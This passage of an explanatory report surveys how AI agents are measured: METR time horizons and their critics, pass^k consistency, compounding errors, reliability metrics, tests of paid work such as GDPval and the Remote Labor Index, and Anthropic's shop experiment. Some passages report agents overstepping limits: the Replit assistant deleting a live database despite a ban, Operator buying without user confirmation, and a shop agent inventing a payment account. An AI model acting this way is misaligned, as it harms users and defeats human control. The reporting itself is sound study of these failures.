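The 2025 paper tested the effect by giving each task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score based on 16 factors. No model completed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because those tasks most resemble an engineer's work. His point is good, but the models tested date from early 2025 or before, when the longest horizons were around an hour, and models have improved greatly since.

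METR largely accepts the objection. It says in its guidance that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate a job. In August 2025 METR also reported that agents' code often passes automatic tests but isn't ready for use because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Agents succeeded substantially less often when people judged the work as a whole.

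TH2's open-ended tasks address part of this criticism, but the time horizon still doesn't measure ordinary work. Company records come closer to doing so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such records that benchmark horizons are far too long. A later section examines that comparison.

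### The human baselines

Witkin considers the human times an even bigger weakness. The programming tasks in the first suite came mainly from HCAST, a collection METR developed, which supplied 97 tasks. The lengths of these tasks are based on 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work.

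Averaging only three attempts per task gives a noisy estimate of how long the task takes. If individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the mean of three will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. These errors largely cancel out across dozens of tasks, but not across a few, and the suite had only a few of the longest tasks.

Hourly pay gave people a reason to work slowly, but bonuses gave them a reason to work quickly. Witkin reports that people who completed a task successfully received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. The fastest person received another bonus, calculated the same way but at the full hourly rate. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour would gain $100 by taking an extra hour but could lose $400 by no longer being the fastest.

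METR agrees that its human times are probably too long, but mainly for a different reason. Its testers have about five years' experience on average, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Naam estimates that such a person could take up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field.

This bias is a serious problem for anyone who uses the graph to estimate how much of an employee's day an agent could take over, but it matters less for the trend. If every recorded time were twice the true one, correcting them would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 6 and GPT-4's from 4 minutes to 2, and the ratio between them would stay at 180. The doubling time changes only if the bias grows or shrinks with the length of the task. It may, since a lack of background knowledge could slow people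 down more on a large project than on a small one.

Contamination could distort the trend more. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which newer models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. METR keeps other tasks private and tests open models on them only through services that retain no data, which should limit further leaks but can't undo earlier ones.

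### The choice of 50%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus argues that generative AI's main weakness is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't show. He also points out that METR's tasks were too easy for the model only when the required success rate was 50%. At 80 or 95%, they would still have been difficult enough.

Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on how easily the output can be checked. A programmer who can test an agent's code in a few minutes may accept discarding half of its attempts, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't use such an agent. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

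METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. The result would also be extremely sensitive to faults in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon at any length. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates.

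This last step is the weakest part of the reply. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, yet its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models', so the two can evidently grow at different rates for a while. Even if a 95% horizon doubled every four months, it would need almost eight doublings, or more than two and a half years, to grow from two minutes to eight hours. Marcus is right that the published data don't show how soon agents will be dependable on long tasks. The next section covers direct measurements of repeated success.

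### Whether the method produces its own trend

*How to game the METR plot* makes a more technical criticism of the straight line on the graph's logarithmic scale. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. It tries to derive the horizons from the models' overall accuracy, without using data on which tasks each model solved.

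Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take about one hour, ten that take two hours, ten that take four, and so on. Each time a new model solves ten more tasks than the last, the horizon doubles. If developers release such a model every few months, the horizon grows exponentially even though the number of solved tasks grows only linearly.

This shows that the exponential growth reflects the choice of unit as much as the progress, so the word "exponential" alone is no reason for alarm. The result is still informative, because the additional tasks do take people longer and the curve doesn't determine how many months pass between one model and the next. METR found that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because all three fits use horizons from the same logistic model.

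Marcus objects to extending the trend line into the future. A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep growing at that rate. AI progress could also slow if chips or energy run short, or if its methods work less well outside coding and mathematics. METR replies that it has seen no evidence of slowing so far. The record supports this, but it can't rule out a change next year.

### Beyond software

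Marcus and Witkin point out that the graph covers software work and provides little evidence about general ability. METR agrees, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, applied the approach to nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, mathematics, computer use, robotics and self-driving. The horizons differed greatly in length but generally grew at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling.

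Even within programming, the kind of task can matter more than its length. In April 2026 METR reported early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, such as reimplementing a codebase of 16,000 lines. An agent that rebuilds an existing program has an unusually clear goal, so it can succeed at work many times longer than its 50% horizon on a mixed set of tasks.

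Agents' time horizons appear much shorter for computer use than for software tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, which puts their 50% horizon for such work well below 45 minutes. Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. OSWorld 2.0's stricter marking accounts for some of this difference, but using the 12-hour figure for office work on a computer would overestimate the agent's horizon by a factor of at least 16.

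## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

A time horizon, whether at 50% or 80%, averages an agent's results over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent would repeat a success on the same task. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works.

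*τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, estimates both from n runs of a task, of which c succeed, and then averages over tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 100%. Both measures equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, and as k increases, pass@k can only rise while pass^k can only fall.

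### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts. The first is erratic and has a 90% chance of solving each task. The second is steady and always solves the same nine tasks out of ten, but never the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% (0.9⁸) | 90% |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 0.64 | 1 |

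As with the expense claims in the first section, most users would be better off with the steady agent, because they can give a person the tasks it always fails and stop checking the rest.

The erratic agent becomes the better choice when software can test each result, because it can try again until it passes and will eventually finish nearly every task, whereas the steady agent will fail the same tasks however often it tries. The steady agent also loses its advantage if every job is new, because the user can't learn in advance which ones it will fail.

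Real agents fall between these extremes, so an average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. If the chance of success p differs from task to task, pass^k is the average of p^k, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows is never lower than the average of p raised to the power k. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 2%. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), an agent based on the same model scored 22.2% on reproducing scientific results, and 8.9% when it had to succeed in all three attempts. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks every time, but most of its successes were on tasks it sometimes failed.

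In the test where GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right all five times, the same inequality means its average success rate on single attempts was at most about 91%. It would reach that rate if it were equally likely to get each question right.

Developers often publish too little data to calculate either measure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run. Even with repeated runs, pass^k depends on what counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives each run a score and sets the pass mark at 0.75. Changing the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models by pass^3, but raising it to 0.90 reduced the rank correlation with the original order to 0.74.

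An agent's pass^k can also stay the same while the tasks it does dependably change. If an update lets it solve ten new tasks every time but makes it unreliable on ten old ones, the total is unchanged, but a customer who relied on the old ones is worse off. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares results task by task and uses McNemar's test, which checks whether the gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain.

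### τ-bench and its successors

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to follow a company's rules while reading and changing a database. The simulated customer phrases the request slightly differently each time, so pass^k also tests whether the agent copes with ordinary variation in conversation. The original release had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, according to *Τ bench*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. The 2025 successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, added telephone-support tasks in which the customer also operates tools. τ³-bench, released in March 2026, added banking tasks and spoken conversations, and corrected errors in the older tasks.

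The corrections matter because a faulty task can make a dependable agent look erratic or overconfident. Reviewers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and a group at Princeton University now uses only the other 26. The most accurate agent in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages 80.0% across those tasks and GAIA, a set of research questions on which no agent scores above 79.2%. It must therefore complete slightly more than 80% of the airline tasks, but this is an average over runs, not a pass^k score. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from average success by dividing pass^3 by pass^1. The erratic agent described above would score 0.81 on this ratio, and the steady one would score 1.

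### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds dependable, but its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

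H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | about 5 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 51 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 513 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress. The table also shows that an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time, but if it must succeed 95% of the time, it can manage only about five steps.

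Like Ord's half-life model, the formula assumes a constant risk and no recovery from errors. But if the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Someone who multiplies step accuracies can therefore badly underestimate an agent that checks its work. The improvement depends on how many of its mistakes the agent notices, and the agents in OSWorld 2.0 did little to repair theirs.

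Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than a simple calculation suggests. If one agent misreads 1% of receipts and the checker independently misses one in ten of those misreadings, 0.1% of receipts go through wrong. But two agents that run on the same model may misread the same faint digit. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

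Errors can also make later errors more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that point until turn 69.

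Sinha and colleagues tested two possible causes of the decline, the length of the text and the model's own earlier errors, by rewriting the history that the model saw. Even with a history of correct answers, some models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length was part of the problem. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, correct histories well but still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

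Reasoning models were largely unaffected. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may not rely on their old answers because they work out each turn afresh. Telling ordinary models to check themselves did not fully solve the problem, but deleting old turns from the prompt reduced it. Deleting history suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but in the ARC-AGI-3 games discussed earlier, discarding old reasoning hurt the agent's performance because it needed what it had learned about the rules.

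Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than office work. Sinha and colleagues also observed self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks. But nearly all current agents reason before acting, so misreading a screen or failing to notice a change is probably a bigger risk for them now than imitating their own mistakes.

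### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues took the four dimensions introduced in the first section from the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
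| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that someone would have to change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
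| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a successful run has a higher confidence rating than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
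| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, and predictability is the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

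An agent's confidence ratings can match its overall success rate (calibration) without separating its successes from its failures (discrimination). Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. Its Brier score, scaled so that 1 is perfect, is 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97, and its user could review only the low-confidence results. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, since ordinary customers can't see a model's internal probabilities.

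The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 GAIA questions and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as date formats and field names.

### What improved and what didn't

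Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA, whose open-ended questions require web research. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Consistency was the weakest area. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again, and outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs difficult to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

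**Robustness** to technical faults was high, and most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with prompt scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a timeout seems more serious than a synonym. One explanation they offer is that a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different search, whereas τ-bench allows few valid actions.

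**Predictability** improved most, but unevenly. Recent models are clearly better calibrated, with the Claude models the best calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and fell for some of the newest models. An agent's confidence may therefore roughly match its overall success rate without showing which tasks it failed. On τ-bench, keeping only the results in which agents were most confident barely raised accuracy for most models and raised it modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A company that had people review only the low-confidence cases would miss many failures.

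**Safety** also improved. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

How large the improvement in reliability looks depends partly on the scale. Even the least robust agent scored 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. The overall average also doesn't show that agents differed much more in predictability (0.43 to 0.84) than in consistency (0.69 to 0.84). The improvement looks larger when measured as the shortfall from a perfect reliability score, which falls by more than half, from 0.31 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.13 for the highest-ranked.

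The score also differs from what a customer would call reliability. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists one agent with 76.2% accuracy and another with 25.7%, and both have an overall reliability of 0.82. The weaker agent gets about three in four questions wrong, but it scores as high because it fails consistently and rates its own confidence reasonably well. This helps someone decide which jobs not to give it.

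Outcome consistency has the same property, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and 0.795 outcome consistency for that model. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 20.5% and 0.761 for a much older model, which is about a third of the accuracy with nearly the same consistency.

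A customer probably cares more about whether a success will repeat, which can be estimated from the same figures. The chance of two successes on the same task is the average of p², which equals (consistency − 1 + 4 × accuracy) / 4. Dividing this by accuracy gives the chance that a second attempt succeeds if the first did, which is 92% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for Claude 3 Haiku. With so few runs per task, agents look more consistent than they are (one that succeeds half the time would have an average measured consistency of 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is 0). Correcting for this lowers the estimates to just under 90% and about 60%. The estimates rest on only 26 tasks, but the difference between them is large. On short customer-service jobs, a success has become a much better sign of further success, even though outcome consistency barely reflects the change.

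Among the 15 agents, the four most accurate also have the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent comes next, at 0.80. Consistency therefore seems to be lowest at middling accuracy, where an agent could either pass or fail more of the tasks, and some of the apparent stagnation may have come from models passing through that range. In response to the related objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

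The experiment may also have disadvantaged newer models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Newer models are mostly reasoning models, so some of their extra variation could come from the setup. The prompt scores have a weakness too, because GPT-4o reworded the instructions, and a small slip, such as turning "three bags" into "three checked bags", changes the task.

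Rabanser and colleagues ran a narrow range of tests. They used one harness per benchmark and did not test Claude Code or Codex, where many people use these models. Neither benchmark includes day-long tasks, which give errors the most time to build up.

Two of the twelve metrics lower an agent's score for taking different actions on different runs, even if every run succeeds. This variation is hardly a fault when a bug can be fixed in several ways, and an agent that can change its approach may cope better with obstacles. It matters more when an auditor must confirm that the agent followed a procedure. Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct result from an unsound process as a failure, because the same process may give a wrong result next time. Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out the two metrics, which has little effect on the main finding. The highest-ranked agent's score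 stays at 0.87, and the lowest-ranked agent's rises from 0.69 to 0.70.

**Newer models.** *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, explains that the first version of the study covered 14 models over 18 months. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study includes neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor any GPT-6 model, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued since mid-2026.

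The final version also corrected two mistakes. The original formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula gives four out of five a score of 0.36. The second mistake was in the harness, which let agents find GAIA's answers in places such as an input file and public websites. An agent that copies an answer will probably copy it every time, which makes it look both capable and consistent. The researchers removed this access, and the main finding still held after both corrections.

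The evidence suggests that an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can tell its own failures from its successes. On open-ended research, accuracy is also a poor guide to how dependable the agent is in general. On short, structured tasks, though, better models repeat their successes more often.

### When a failure can't be undone

Success rates count all failures equally, even though some do far more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix. The second agent's failures have included permanently deleting shared documents and overwriting a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

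They also discuss real cases. The Replit assistant mentioned earlier deleted a live database when it was forbidden to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without getting the required confirmation from the user. Both agents were trying to help, and no attacker was involved, but each exceeded its authority in a way that had consequences outside the conversation.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed both weaknesses before release. For Replit, they would have measured how severe the errors were and checked whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deletion when they reworded the instructions or changed the task. For Operator, they would have looked for purchases without confirmation and runs in which the agent skipped its usual pause. The tests are sensible, but the researchers chose them after the failures were known and did not run them on either product.

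Checking whether an agent followed the rules, as well as whether it did damage, can catch a problem before it causes harm. In another example, an airline agent accepts a booking reference instead of verifying the caller's identity, then changes the booking. The caller is the real customer, so the change does no harm, and a scorer that checked only the final booking would record a success. But a stranger who guessed a reference could get a booking changed in the same way.

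Fairly recent models still commit serious violations. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of cases on the airline tasks, and its harm score of 0.375 corresponds to an average severity of 0.625, between medium and high. The severity figure is rough because there were only a handful of violations and another model, GPT-4o, judged them.

Even a separate safety score can hide the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a trivial violation in 4%, even though a business that could tolerate the second agent for years might not survive a month with the first.

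Rare failures are also hard to observe. If an agent deletes something important once in 1,000 tasks, there is an 88% chance that five runs of 26 tasks will show no deletions (0.999¹³⁰). An agent that does 200 tasks a day would delete something important about once every five days.

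## How do agents perform on paid and professional work?

Two tests of professional work released in autumn 2025 gave very different impressions. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat an experienced professional in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

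*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations, those with the highest total earnings in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file.

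The main scores cover 220 of these tasks. Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. For each model, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and each took over an hour on average. Graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because work from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence, but the average over 1,980 is much steadier.

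*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis, and together cost about $144,000. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement on these verdicts. This is weak evidence that the verdicts are reliable, because evaluators will nearly always agree when almost every project fails.

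| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 have public scores | 240 |
| Fields | 44 occupations in nine sectors | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) |
| Question for the judge | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
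| Later score | 83.0% (March 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.4, and newer models have probably passed it. On RLI, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that by 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 21.3%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

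The Center for AI Safety calculates that the top score doubles every three months. That rate fits the figures so far, but it would bring the score to 100% in under four months, so the pace has to slow soon. More generous test conditions explain part of the rise. At launch, each agent had up to $30 to spend per project. By July, agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

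### Why the scores are so far apart

The gap between GDPval and RLI scores appears even when the same model takes both tests. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 on GDPval in December 2025, and the model scored 2.5% on RLI, although its reasoning settings may have differed.

The available evidence does not support task length as the explanation for the gap, even though RLI projects take people about four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on RLI did not fall as human working time rose. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. This evidence is limited, because Fable 5's 15.8% success rate amounts to only 38 successes spread over projects of every length. Still, it is a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to freelance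 work in general.

File types probably matter more. GDPval includes some video, audio and design files, but much of it consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which models can produce with scripts. Many RLI projects require several visual files that are consistent with one another. Scale Labs found inconsistencies in 14.8% of the early failures, such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. In July, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. The agents' early successes were mostly in audio editing, logos, reports and data retrieval.

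GDPval and RLI differ little in the context they supply, because both give the agent everything it needs. A GDPval request contains the full background, and RLI leaves out jobs that require talking to the client. This makes both tests easier than an ordinary job, where finding out what someone wants can be much of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval requests, models did worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that improve on such tests to become more useful in practice, but argue that even high scores wouldn't show that agents can take over whole digital professions.

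The acceptance standard is probably the other large factor. GDPval ranks pieces of work, so a model can win with something nobody would pay for if the professional's version was worse. RLI requires the whole project to be good enough, and one missing file can make it fail. Small errors therefore add up across the parts of a project, as they do over the steps of a long task. Incomplete work appeared in 35.7% of the early failures and poor quality in 45.6%. RLI's evaluators also know which version is the professional's, which may make them stricter with the model's.

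Replacing these human evaluators with a model would have overstated the agents' performance. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older agents, for which people had accepted 3.3% of projects. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still track relative progress. But a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to spot the fake bathroom picture, and the agents it grades are weak at that kind of computer use.

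In other recent tests, agents also completed much of a job more often than all of it. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which spans 55 sub-industries, with an average score of 77.4%, but it passed only 45.9% of the tasks. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Fable 5.2, the leader on RLI, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

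### Running a shop

All of these tests end when the agent hands in its work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a more open-ended test, run in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat program Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

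The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but its business lost money, starting with about $1,000 and ending below $800. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it didn't take the sale. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April, it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

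Most of these were errors of judgement, and many could recur because customers kept asking for favours. An agent running a shop has to resist bad requests every day, rather than once as in a benchmark task, and one generous promise can become a precedent for the next customer.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent got a customer database, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and better web access. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the required price and delivery checks. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It reduced discounts but approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about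 eight times as often as it refused them.

The newer agent was still easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until a staff member pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. It also proposed hiring someone to deal with shoplifting at a wage below California's legal minimum. Staff often tried to provoke mistakes, so an ordinary shop might see fewer such incidents. The models and the tools changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the better results.

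### Research questions with no known answer

In research, an agent has to decide which approach is worth pursuing and recognise when one has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tabular data differs from the data a model was built to handle. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, $3,000 for model use, access to graphics chips and six days, including a one-day extension. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

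The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for more readable writing. Before the test, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

The authors rejected both agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals, found they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called a huge leap. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and both papers exceeded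 the conference's page limit.

AI reviewers raised many of the human experts' objections before the experts did, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents needed a different approach, but they mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They didn't hide their negative results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

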